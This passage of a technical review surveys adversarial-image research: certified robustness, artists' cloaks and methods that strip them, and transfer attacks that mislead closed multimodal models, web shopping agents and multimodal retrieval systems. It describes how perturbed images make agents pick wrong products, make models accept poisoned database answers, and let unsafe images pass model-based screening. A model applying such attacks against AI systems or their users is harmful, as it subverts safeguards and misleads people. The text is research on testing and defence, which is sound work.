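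Certification remains slow. *RRISE* (2026) points out that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at Cohen and colleagues' rate of 110 seconds per image takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. It instead uses a network to predict the vote shares directly, then a calibration step to turn the predictions into radii with a statistical guarantee. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) treats the base classifier as linear near each image and reports a nearly tenfold speed-up.

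### What a certificate covers

A certificate holds against every attack within the radius, including attacks by someone who knows the whole system. With Cohen and colleagues' settings, the chance that sampling produced too large a radius is at most 0.1% per image. The certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same. A misclassified image can also have a large radius, so certified accuracy counts only correct labels.

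The guarantee is of little use for the ℓ∞ budgets in most filter tests. Changing every value of a 224×224 picture by one colour step gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.52, which is larger than most of the ImageNet radii above. The usual budget of 4/255 allows four times that length. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models*, criticise earlier certified defences for models with hidden internals because they cover only ℓ2. Their method trains a copy of the model on its outputs, smooths the copy and calculates radii in several norms.

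Other kinds of noise suit other norms. Turning one pixel from black to white is a larger change than any CIFAR-10 radius in the table, but its ℓ1 size is only 3. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, an earlier method using uniform noise certified 29.2% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ1 radius of 3.

A system in ordinary use would probably classify far fewer noisy copies of each image than certification requires. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image but abstained on 12% of unattacked images, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies.

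An attacker can force more abstentions without leaving the certified radius. In the example above, a perturbation of length 0.5 could reduce the share for "dog" to 61%. With 100 copies and two competing labels, the system answers at the 0.1% error level only if one label gets at least 67 votes, so it would usually abstain. The certificate guarantees that the true majority label stays the same, but a small sample may not be enough to identify that label.

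### Certified radii and successful attacks

A certified radius is a lower bound on the smallest successful perturbation, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. Cohen and colleagues measured the gap by running a version of PGD against their smoothed ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.25. Among images with a certified radius R, the attack succeeded on 17% within 1.5R and on 53% within 2R. So for about half the images, the smallest successful perturbation is less than twice the certified radius. For the rest, it may be larger, or the attack may have failed to find it.

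Part of the gap arises because the theorem uses only one number, p. The bound is exact for a linear classifier with two labels, but other classifiers can be far more robust than p suggests. Suppose an input is a single number, σ is 1, and f answers "cat" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "dog" everywhere else. At 0, about 54% of noisy copies fall in the "dog" regions, so the certified radius is only 0.1. But moving the input in either direction increases that share, so no perturbation can make "cat" win. The limited number of noisy copies widens the gap further.

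At small ℓ2 budgets, certified accuracy is now fairly close to accuracy measured under attack. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of images, while DiffPure scored 70.0% under attacks with exact gradients. The gap is wider at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, where the perturbation's ℓ2 norm can reach 1.74. DiffPure scored 43.5% under attack at that budget, but Cohen and colleagues could certify only 14% of images even at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5. These figures come from different systems, so they do not bound the accuracy of any one classifier.

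## Artists' image cloaks and what people can see

In the cases so far, an attacker perturbs an image and a defender filters it. The roles are reversed when artists try to keep image generators from copying their work. The artist adds a perturbation, called a cloak, before posting a picture online, and anyone who wants to train a generator on the picture can filter it first. Customers see the cloaked picture, so a stronger cloak directly hurts the artist. According to the University of Cambridge, people have downloaded two such tools, Glaze and Nightshade, almost nine million times.

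### How a cloak misleads a generator

A forger usually imitates an artist's style by fine-tuning a public text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, which means training it further on a few of the artist's pictures. The model's encoder converts each picture into a smaller array of numbers, called its latent representation, and its denoiser learns to remove noise from these arrays. A cloak can target either the encoder or the denoiser.

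Glaze targets the encoder. As *Glaze* (2023) describes, it works in three steps:

1. Choose a target style that differs clearly from the artist's own, such as Van Gogh's oil painting.
2. Repaint the picture in that style with a style-transfer model, which keeps the content.
3. Search for a perturbation δ that makes the encoder's output for the original picture resemble its output for the repainted one.

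If x is the original, x_T the repainted version and Φ the encoder, the third step minimises

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x_T)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x + δ, x) − p, 0)

LPIPS is a measure of visible difference, explained below, and p is the budget. The second term is zero until the visible difference reaches p, then grows steadily as the difference increases. So p is a soft limit, which the search can exceed if the first term improves enough. A model trained on the cloaked pictures should learn the target style, or an incoherent mixture of that style and the artist's own.

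The repainted version directs the perturbation at style. Earlier cloaks, made to defeat face recognition, shifted all of a picture's features. A generator's features also represent objects, positions and colours, so such a cloak uses much of its perturbation budget on features unrelated to style. Two of these older tools protected artists poorly even when their cloaks were highly visible.

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes two other tools. Mist uses PGD to move a picture's latent representation towards that of an unrelated image. Anti-DreamBooth targets the denoiser, alternating between fine-tuning a model and changing the perturbation to increase that model's error. Both use an ordinary ℓ∞ budget, which Hönig and colleagues set to 8/255.

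PhotoGuard instead aims to stop people from editing a picture with a generator. It shrinks the picture's feature vector towards zero, leaving the model little information to work with. *Glaze* argues that this indiscriminate approach does not prevent style imitation.

### Measuring visible change

The ℓp norms are a rough guide to what people notice. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that closeness in these norms is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. For example, shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel greatly changes many pixel values but is hard to see.

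A small distance can also separate images with different meanings. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows a handwritten 7 and a 9 that are only 19.9 apart in ℓ1. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 gives an ℓ1 distance of 235, yet the digit usually remains readable.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of two images by their brightness, contrast and pattern. For patches with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σₓᵧ,

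SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0–255 scale. Identical patches score 1, and the score for a whole image is the average over its patches. These three changes all have an ℓ∞ size of 8/255:

| Patch | Change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Flat mid-grey | Checkerboard of +8 and −8 | 0.48 |
| Unrelated texture with a standard deviation of 40 | The same checkerboard | 0.98 |
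| Flat mid-grey | Every value raised by 8 | 0.998 |

SSIM therefore accounts for texture hiding small changes, which ℓ∞ does not. But it compares patches position by position, so it penalises movement too heavily. Shifting a patch of one-pixel stripes, with the same contrast as the texture above, sideways by one pixel gives an SSIM of about −0.96, although the patch looks the same. Many programs also compute SSIM on brightness alone, so they miss colour changes.

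Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares two images by passing them through a trained vision network and adding up the weighted differences between the features it computes for each, so a lower score means greater similarity. Its developers fitted the weights to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original.

LPIPS puts no limit on how far any one colour value can move. Like SSIM, it averages over the image, so a conspicuous mark in a small area may barely affect the score. It also relies on a neural network, which adversarial perturbations can mislead.

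Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, computed perturbations that hide a chosen object from models that answer questions about images. They noticed that the changes were easier to see in flat areas than in textured ones, though they did not test this with viewers. These are their results for one model, BLIP-2:

| ℓ∞ limit | Object still detected | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
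| 20/255 | 30.8% | 0.938 | 0.039 |
| 51/255 | 12.2% | 0.804 | 0.175 |
| None | 6.1% | 0.893 | 0.097 |

Without a limit, the attack hid the object more often than with a limit of 51/255, and it left the image closer to the original by both measures. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attribute this to texture. A single limit allows no more change in foliage than in a clear sky, even though viewers might miss larger changes in foliage. The attack also stopped once it had hidden the object, so the limited version may have run longer and accumulated more visible changes.

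### What artists accept

The *Glaze* researchers showed each of 1,156 artists three pairs of pictures, an original and its cloaked version, and asked whether they would post the cloaked one on their own website. In a separate test, artists compared imitations with the original artist's work and rated how well the cloak had protected it. The last column gives the share of ratings that were "successful" or "very successful":

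| LPIPS budget | Artists willing to post the picture | Protection rated successful |
|---|---|---|
| No cloak | – | 4.6% |
| 0.03 | 94.3% | – |
| 0.05 | over 92% | 93.3% |
| 0.1 | – | 95.9% |
| 0.2 | about 33% | 96.1% |

Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.2 increased protection by less than three percentage points and reduced willingness by about 60 points. The researchers chose 0.05 for their other experiments.

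The survey measured what artists would tolerate rather than what they could see. A cloak at 0.2 is clearly visible, yet a third of the artists would have used it. Some said that losing their style to imitators would be worse than losing image quality, and over 80% of artists already protected their work with watermarks or low-resolution copies. The artists answered on the assumption that the cloak would work, and fewer might accept visible damage if a forger could remove the cloak.

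### Cloaks after purification

*Glaze* reports that its cloaks withstood filtering. When the forger added noise to the pictures or compressed them as JPEGs, artists still rated the protection as successful at least 87% of the time. When the forger then tried to repair the imitations' quality, the figure was at least 85%. These ratings counted an imitation that looked bad as a success for the cloak, so a filter that removed the cloak but spoiled the picture would not have lowered them much.

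Hönig and colleagues tested purification more thoroughly. They cloaked 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, using Glaze at its highest setting and Mist and Anti-DreamBooth at 8/255. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the cloaked pictures, with and without purifying them first. For each of ten prompts, five people compared the resulting image with one from a model trained on uncloaked art, judging quality and style separately.

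If purification removed every effect of the cloak, people would prefer the forger's image 50% of the time. With the most effective of the four purification methods, the median preference rate across artists was above 40% for each of the three tools. The average was 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones, so the method did not depend on the model having already been trained on the artist's work.

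Glaze was weaker than expected even without purification. People preferred images from a model trained on cloaked pictures 30% of the time, whereas the original Glaze results implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues traced the difference to small changes in the fine-tuning software and settings, which an artist cannot control.

They also report that a forger who tries all four methods and keeps the best image for each prompt does better than one with uncloaked art. The comparison favours the first forger, because the same votes select the best image and score it. If all four methods matched the uncloaked baseline and people voted at random, the best of four would still score about 72% on average, so the results for single methods are better evidence.

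Glaze 2.0 and Mist v2, stronger cloaks that appeared after the main study, changed images more visibly, but the same purification still allowed close imitation. Hönig and colleagues tested this on only one artist's work. Glaze's developers then released version 2.1 to resist these methods and, according to *GLEAN* (2024), said that purification also reduced picture quality. *GLEAN* nevertheless reports promising results in removing version 2.1 cloaks.

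Hönig and colleagues tested whether purification reduces image quality by applying it to uncloaked originals from six artists. People preferred the purified version for quality half the time and for style 48.3% of the time. The test used two pictures per artist, so it could have missed a small loss.

The artist also cannot change a cloak once someone has downloaded the picture, so the forger can wait for a better purifier, and the cloak must survive filters that nobody has built yet. Old uncloaked pictures help the forger too. In the *Glaze* tests, the protection rating fell to 87.2% when only a quarter of the forger's training pictures had cloaks.

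### Detecting and removing cloaks

Cloaking tools are public, so anyone can make pairs of cloaked and uncloaked pictures and train a network to tell them apart. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) did this for several tools, including Nightshade, which is designed to make a model associate images with the wrong concepts. LightShed identified 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. The researchers report that it also removed the cloaks effectively.

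*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that LightShed relies on cloaks having a more regular structure than the pictures they alter. Software can therefore easily detect a cloak that people can't see. In the original *Glaze* tests, a general-purpose outlier detector found fewer than 53% of cloaked pictures.

Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, found that general-purpose image models can weaken or remove six kinds of protection, including watermarks, so removing a cloak no longer requires a specialised tool. In one test, they used Mist-cloaked Van Gogh paintings to fine-tune a generator, then had an image classifier rank the styles of its output. Van Gogh was among the top three styles for 1.3% of images with the cloak intact, 48.2% after a specialised removal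 method and 74.6% after a general-purpose model. Even after the general-purpose model, Van Gogh ranked first for only 4.1% of images, so the imitations may still have been imperfect.

They also conclude that LightShed fails against Mist. In one study, 15 participants preferred images based on uncloaked cat photographs to images based on LightShed's output in over 85% of pairs. But they did not rate images based on cloaked photographs significantly worse than those based on uncloaked ones. LightShed's processing may therefore have damaged the pictures, whether or not it removed the cloak.

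An artist could respond with an adaptive cloak, one computed to survive the purifier. Pleimling and colleagues tried this with UnGANable, a tool that protects face photographs from editing, by passing each picture through the purifier after every optimisation step. The adaptive cloaks protected only about three of 17 pictures whose original cloaks had all failed. The optimisation stopped improving after four steps, so the result may partly reflect a weak search. Attacks on diffusion purifiers also looked weak until researchers computed better gradients.

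Pleimling and colleagues suggest putting more of the perturbation into low frequencies, which purifiers may disturb less. Smooth perturbations also survived filters in the classifier tests described earlier, but they were easier to see than less smooth ones of the same ℓ∞ size.

### Face photographs and the size of the cloak

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fragile by Design*, tested four cloaks meant to stop a generator from learning a person's face. All had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, and most left visible stripes or semi-transparent patterns. The filters were conventional smoothing, DiffPure and GrIDPure, a variant of DiffPure that works on overlapping sections of the picture. The table gives the share of generated portraits in which software found no face, so higher figures mean better protection:

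| Cloak | No filter | Smoothing | DiffPure | GrIDPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | – | – | – |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 90% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| HF-ADB | 13% | 10% | 17% | 26% |
| SimAC | 100% | 13% | 23% | 30% |
| DisDiff | 87% | 17% | 23% | 13% |

Three of the cloaks worked well only on unfiltered photographs. HF-ADB, which concentrates its changes in fine detail, gave no protection by this measure even without a filter. Each figure comes from 30 images of one person, so ten-point differences between filters mean little.

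Chen and colleagues conclude that no cloak kept its protective effect, but Anti-DreamBooth kept some of it after smoothing. When the software found a face, the face's average similarity to the real person was 0.31, compared with 0.44 when the model was trained on uncloaked photographs.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats*, tested a face cloak at four budgets. They measured how closely an edit of the cloaked photograph matched the edit that the forger wanted, using a version of SSIM that compares images at several scales. Lower scores mean better protection:

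| ℓ∞ budget | Diffusion-based editor | StarGAN editor |
|---|---|---|
| No cloak | 0.852 | 0.999 |
| 2/255 | 0.646 | 0.592 |
| 4/255 | 0.583 | 0.554 |
| 8/255 | 0.481 | 0.426 |
| 16/255 | 0.405 | 0.291 |

Against both editors, a perturbation of 2/255 had nearly half or more of the effect of one at 16/255. The paper mentions no filter in this experiment, so the figures do not show how large a cloak must be to survive one.

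In a separate test with JPEG compression, the score was 0.607. If that test used the paper's default budget of 6/255, compression weakened the cloak about as much as reducing the budget to 3/255 or less. The researchers also tested noise and resizing, but no purifier.

### Does the change need to be invisible?

Requiring an imperceptible change keeps experiments well defined. If people cannot see a perturbation, the original label must still be right, and researchers don't have to check each image. Without a limit on the change, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and call the result a successful attack. Invisibility also matters in practice to anyone who must hide a change or, like an artist, preserve the look of a picture.

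*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that many real attackers don't need to hide their changes to an image. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter, for instance, may only need the picture to remain recognisable. If researchers study a set of rules for attackers for security reasons, the paper asks them to give at least one realistic example of an attacker bound by those rules.

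Cloaking meets that requirement better than most classifier attacks because the artist has a clear reason to limit visible damage, but the survey does not support a fixed threshold of invisibility. The artists' tolerance fell as the cloak grew stronger, yet some would have accepted a plainly visible one. A perturbation budget based on their answers would depend on the artist, the picture and how much protection the cloak still gave after purification.

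## Multimodal models and web agents

Multimodal models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini accept images as well as text. A vision encoder turns an image into lists of numbers, called features, which a language model uses to answer a question or choose an action. An attacker can therefore try to cause a false description or a click on the wrong product, instead of a wrong label. Researchers usually allow larger perturbations for these models than in classifier tests. A limit of 16/255 is common for closed models, and one study of web agents allows up to 64/255.

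### Why attacks on closed models transfer

Attackers cannot compute gradients for closed models because the weights are not public. Searching by trial and error is slow. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports about 800 queries per image for one such attack. Most attackers instead compute the adversarial image using public encoders, usually versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

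Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, introduced one of these transfer attacks, FRA-Attack. It takes a source picture x and an unrelated target picture xₜ, and looks for a perturbation that makes three CLIP encoders give them similar features:

minimise Σⱼ Wⱼ · distance(fⱼ(x + δ), fⱼ(xₜ)), with max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

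Here fⱼ is an encoder and Wⱼ is its weight. If the closed model's encoder responds similarly, the model will describe the target picture.

Transfer attacks need larger budgets because the public encoders are only a rough guide to the closed one. Suppose the closed model is linear and all its weights have the same size. An attacker who knows the weights moves every colour value in the right direction. An attacker guided by another model might move 60% of them in the right direction and 40% in the wrong one. The net effect is then 60 − 40 = 20% as large, so this attacker needs five times the budget for the same effect.

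Using several encoders helps find directions that they share. With one encoder instead of three, FRA-Attack's success at 16/255 fell from 43% to 6% on GPT-5.4, from 82% to 23% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 55% to 14% on Gemini 3 Flash. FRA-Attack also weakens the fine detail in its gradients, which Yuan and colleagues consider specific to each encoder. It multiplies each frequency component by (1 − d)^1.5, where d runs from 0 for a flat tone to 1 for the finest pattern. This step had a smaller effect, raising success by four to six percentage points on GPT-5.4 and Claude but lowering it by about two on Gemini.

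### Success at different budgets

Yuan and colleagues scored each attack by having the closed model describe both the attacked picture and the target picture. GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.5 counted as success. GPT-4o was instructed to give 0.5–0.7 to descriptions with the same subject but different perspectives or missing details, so an attack could succeed without reproducing the whole target scene.

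Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, used nearly the same test for O-Attack, which matches features from several late layers of each encoder and also uses captions. The table gives average success rates. The FRA-Attack figures come from 100 pairs of pictures and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash), and the O-Attack figures from six commercial models:

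| ℓ∞ budget | FRA-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% | – |
| 8/255 | 28.3% | 47.7% |
| 12/255 | – | 67.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% | 81.4% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% | – |

FRA-Attack almost never worked at 4/255. Athalye and Carlini's targeted attack, which had full access, succeeded every time against the guided denoiser at the same perturbation limit, although forcing one of 1,000 labels is a different task from changing a description.

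Linear interpolation between the measured points puts 50% success at about 13/255 for FRA-Attack and about 8.5/255 for O-Attack. The two studies used different sets of models, but O-Attack was also stronger on GPT-5.4 alone, with 77.2% success at 16/255 compared with 44.5% for FRA-Attack on 1,000 pairs. Small differences between the studies mean little, since an older attack, M-Attack-V2, scored 37.9% on GPT-5.4 in one study and 46.5% in the other, perhaps because Yuan and colleagues turned off its search for extra target pictures.

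The required similarity affects the result as much as the budget does. These are FRA-Attack's success rates at 16/255 on 1,000 pairs:

| Similarity rating above | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.4% | 94.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| 0.7 | 26.8% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.8% | 12.1% | 4.0% |

### Newer models

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, August 2026) tested another transfer attack on three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. At 16/255, the attack succeeded on an average of 66.7% of 1,000 pairs. On six slightly older commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the average was 75.0%.

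Letting a model reason for longer does not reliably protect it against adversarial images. Yuan and colleagues found that turning on reasoning changed FRA-Attack's success rate by less than three percentage points on each of three models. Nie, Zhang and colleagues found that O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort. A likely explanation is that the encoder represents the image incorrectly before the reasoning starts.

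A closed model can also be a poor filter for unsafe images. When Nie, Zhang and colleagues asked models to detect such images, GPT-5.5 identified 76.3% of the originals but only 9.1% of the versions altered by O-Attack. Claude Opus 4.8 identified 65.7% of the originals and 1.0% of the altered versions.

### Filters in front of closed models

Yuan and colleagues note that the internal visual designs of these commercial systems are not public. Tests through the providers' interfaces include the effect of any resizing, recompression or screening that the providers apply, but experimenters cannot tell from the tests what those steps are, or switch them off to measure their effect.

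An experimenter can, however, add a filter before sending the picture. Yuan and colleagues tried three on 100 pairs at 16/255. The attack took no account of JPEG or blur:

| Added filter | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 82% | 55% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 48% | 80% | 55% |
| Gaussian blur, 5×5, σ = 0.5 | 3% | 29% | 22% |
| Crop to 90%, then enlarge | 59% | 83% | 63% |

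JPEG compression made no clear difference to attack success, and cropping did not reduce it on any model. FRA-Attack uses random crops while computing the perturbation, which probably makes the perturbation less sensitive to cropping.

A Gaussian filter with σ = 0.5 cut average attack success from 60% to 18%, which is puzzling because the blur is mild. It keeps about 57% of the amplitude of a pattern that repeats every two pixels and 94% of one that repeats every eight. JPEG compression also removes fine detail but had no such effect. Yuan and colleagues do not explain the difference, and they did not measure how blur affected descriptions of unattacked images. An attacker who expected blur could include it in the optimisation, as FRA-Attack already does with crops.

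### Web agents built on open models

A web agent takes a screenshot, chooses an element on the page and acts on it. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) describes how software usually converts the model's written answer into a browser command. If the model misreads an image, the agent can therefore make a purchase by mistake.

Many web agents use open models, which often gives attackers better access than they have to closed models. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) introduced PRAC, which alters a product's picture so that it draws too much of the model's attention. The attack also worked on fine-tuned versions of the open models used to compute it, so privately fine-tuning a public model does not by itself prevent the attack.

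*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced PRAC's success on the open model Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%. Optimising the attack through JPEG raised the success rate to 53.3%. The study compares such simple filters with diffusion purifiers.

### Purifying full-resolution pages

Lin and colleagues built their main agent on Qwen3-VL-8B and gave it two tasks. In a web shop, it had to pick the requested product from five on a 960×540 page, and the attacker could change only the 176×176 photograph of one wrong product. In TextVQA, it answered questions about text in photographs, and the attacker could change the whole photograph.

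The study uses perturbations of 8/255, which it calls imperceptible, for TextVQA and 64/255, which it calls perceptible, for the shop. Two people classified the altered product photographs at least as accurately as the originals, so the correct choice remained clear even when the change was visible.

Even perturbations with a large budget could fail after ordinary web processing. Lin and colleagues tested two kinds, both limited to 64/255, by halving the photographs' size, compressing them with JPEG at quality 75 and enlarging them again. Low-frequency perturbations misled the unprotected agent on 41 of 60 pages, but only 2 after this processing. Perturbations optimised to survive compression, resizing, noise and blur worked on 37 pages before the processing and 31 after it.

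The study's simple filters were JPEG, colour-depth reduction and added Gaussian noise. Its main purifier, Divide-and-Conquer (DC), adds more noise where the model's attention is highest and less elsewhere. The original DC takes 200 denoising steps. Lin and colleagues made a four-step version, DC-4, and a stronger one, DC-4+, which raises the noise level outside the high-attention areas from 0.2 to 0.3. Under the usual noise schedule, this raises the noise from about 92 to 157 colour steps relative to the picture, while the perturbation is at most 64.

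DC's diffusion model works on 256×256 images. DC's original code shrinks the whole input to that size, which can make small writing unreadable. On 250 TextVQA questions, shrinking the images reduced clean accuracy by 35.7 percentage points (95% interval 29.5 to 42.0). Lin and colleagues instead divided the full-resolution image into overlapping tiles. With tiling, using a single copy purified by DC-4 lowered accuracy by 10.8 points on average (6.9 to 14.9), and voting over 20 copies reduced the loss to 4.0 points (0.5 to 7.6).

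The next table gives the web-shop results at 64/255, with 95% intervals in brackets. Clean cost is the accuracy lost on 200 unattacked pages. The attacked samples contain 60 pages, except for SSNI and DiffCAP, which have 20. The static column uses the most damaging of eight perturbations for each page and filter:

| Filter | Clean cost (points) | Accuracy, static attack | Accuracy, adaptive attack |
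|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 [1.0, 5.5] | 40.0% [28.3, 51.7] | 8.3% [1.7, 16.7] |
| Added noise, 16 colour steps | 3.4 [0.3, 6.8] | 39.6% [28.3, 51.3] | 12.1% [5.0, 20.0] |
| Diffusion, one noise level (0.2) | 4.0 [1.0, 7.5] | 85.0% [75.0, 93.3] | 50.8% [38.3, 63.3] |
| DC-4 | 3.0 [−0.3, 6.5] | 87.5% [79.2, 94.2] | 57.5% [45.0, 70.0] |
| DC-4+ | 5.3 [1.5, 9.3] | 89.2% [81.7, 95.8] | 80.8% [70.8, 90.0] |
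| SSNI | 2.5 [0.0, 5.5] | 45.0% [25.0, 65.0] | 30.0% [10.0, 50.0] |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 [−1.0, 3.0] | 25.0% [10.0, 45.0] | 10.0% [0.0, 25.0] |

A filter can always gain robustness by damaging the picture more, so Lin and colleagues compared filters that reduced accuracy on clean images by similar amounts. DC-4 and JPEG at quality 60 both lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points, but accuracy under the static attack was more than twice as high with DC-4. Lowering the JPEG quality to 10 raised accuracy under attack to 68.3% but increased the loss on clean images to 7.5 points.

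DC-4's advantage held on 273 new attacked pages, where it kept 83.2% accuracy, while the best simple filter with a similar loss of accuracy on clean pages kept 44.0%. The advantage also held on a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Attempts to tailor the noise to the attack did not help. SSNI's estimate of the noise a picture needs hardly changed when the perturbation was smooth, presumably because smooth changes resemble ordinary content. On the full set of 60 pages, a fixed noise level that reduced clean accuracy by the same amount kept 18.3 points more accuracy than SSNI (8.3 to 30.0). Removing DC-4's attention map made no clear difference.

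The TextVQA tests allowed perturbations of up to 8/255, and the attacker did not know which filter the agent used. On 126 photographs, accuracy was 22.8% without a filter, 57.1% with JPEG at quality 20 and 87.6% with DC-4. Accuracy with JPEG had been 66.9% before the tests included an attack trained to work after compression at qualities as low as 10. As in Shin and Song's tests, JPEG looked stronger when the attacker had prepared for the wrong quality.

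### The same-page adaptive attack

In the adaptive test, the attacker knows the filter and the exact page the agent will see. The attack takes 60 gradient steps through the filter and the model, using BPDA for JPEG and exact gradients for the purifiers. For random filters, it averages over two noise draws per step. Lin and colleagues computed two new perturbations for each page and counted the worst result among these and the earlier static attack.

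Simple filters lost most of their apparent protection. Accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% with added noise. DC-4's accuracy fell 30 points to 57.5%, while DC-4+ lost only about eight points.

Lin and colleagues describe the purifiers' adaptive results as upper bounds, and their checks support that caution. On 20 pages, they ran the attack for 180 steps and added a restart. Accuracy with the single-level purifier fell from 95.0% to 80.0%, so 60 steps had not been enough. With DC-4, it fell only from 97.5% to 95.0%. Both starting figures are far above the 50.8% and 57.5% in the main test, which suggests that the check used easier pages or only some of the perturbations. The check therefore gives limited support to the main result for DC-4.

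Using eight noise draws instead of two at the end of the longer attack made little difference. Lin and colleagues did not report results of the longer attack on DC-4+, the purifier with the best adaptive score (80.8%), so that score could still fall, as DiffPure's early scores did.

### The cost to ordinary use

When Lin and colleagues purified only the product photographs, the agent lost about as much accuracy on clean pages as when they purified the whole page. The agent relies on those photographs to choose, so the filter has to alter pixels that the agent needs. DC-4 took 1.05 seconds to produce each purified copy of a page, compared with 45.57 seconds for the 200-step version.

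*Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a database for pictures and text related to the user's question and gives them to the model. For each targeted question, the attacker adds five picture-text pairs containing a false answer to the database. In one version of the attack, each added picture is perturbed so that the search system computes similar features for it and the user's picture.

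The attacker had full access to the search system but not to the model that wrote the answer. These are the results on OVEN, a database of 335,135 picture–text pairs, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the answers to 50 questions:

| ℓ∞ budget | Malicious pairs retrieved | Attacker's answer given | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 83% | 64% | 32% |
| 16/255 | 93% | 84% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 95% | 88% | 8% |

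Liu, Yuan and colleagues then purified the whole database and the malicious pictures with a diffusion-based method. With perturbations of 32/255, retrieval of the malicious pairs fell by 65 percentage points, and the share of answers chosen by the attacker fell by 66. But purification also lowered accuracy from 82% to 70% when there was no attack. The processing took about 23 hours on four high-end graphics processors, or roughly one processor-second per picture.

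Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Under attack, accuracy was about 62% with purification and 8% without it, compared with the original 82%. Purification therefore raises accuracy by 54 points on attacked questions but lowers it by 12 on ordinary ones, so it improves average accuracy only if attackers target more than about 18% of questions. A defender might still use it if attacks were much rarer, because a false answer chosen by an attacker can do more harm than an ordinary mistake.

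The attack was not designed to withstand purification, so an adaptive version might keep more of its success. An attacker can also avoid the filter's main effect by leaving the image unperturbed. In the other version of *Poisoned-MRAG*, the attacker adds the user's own picture to the database with a false description, and purification reduced the share of attacker-chosen answers by only four percentage points.
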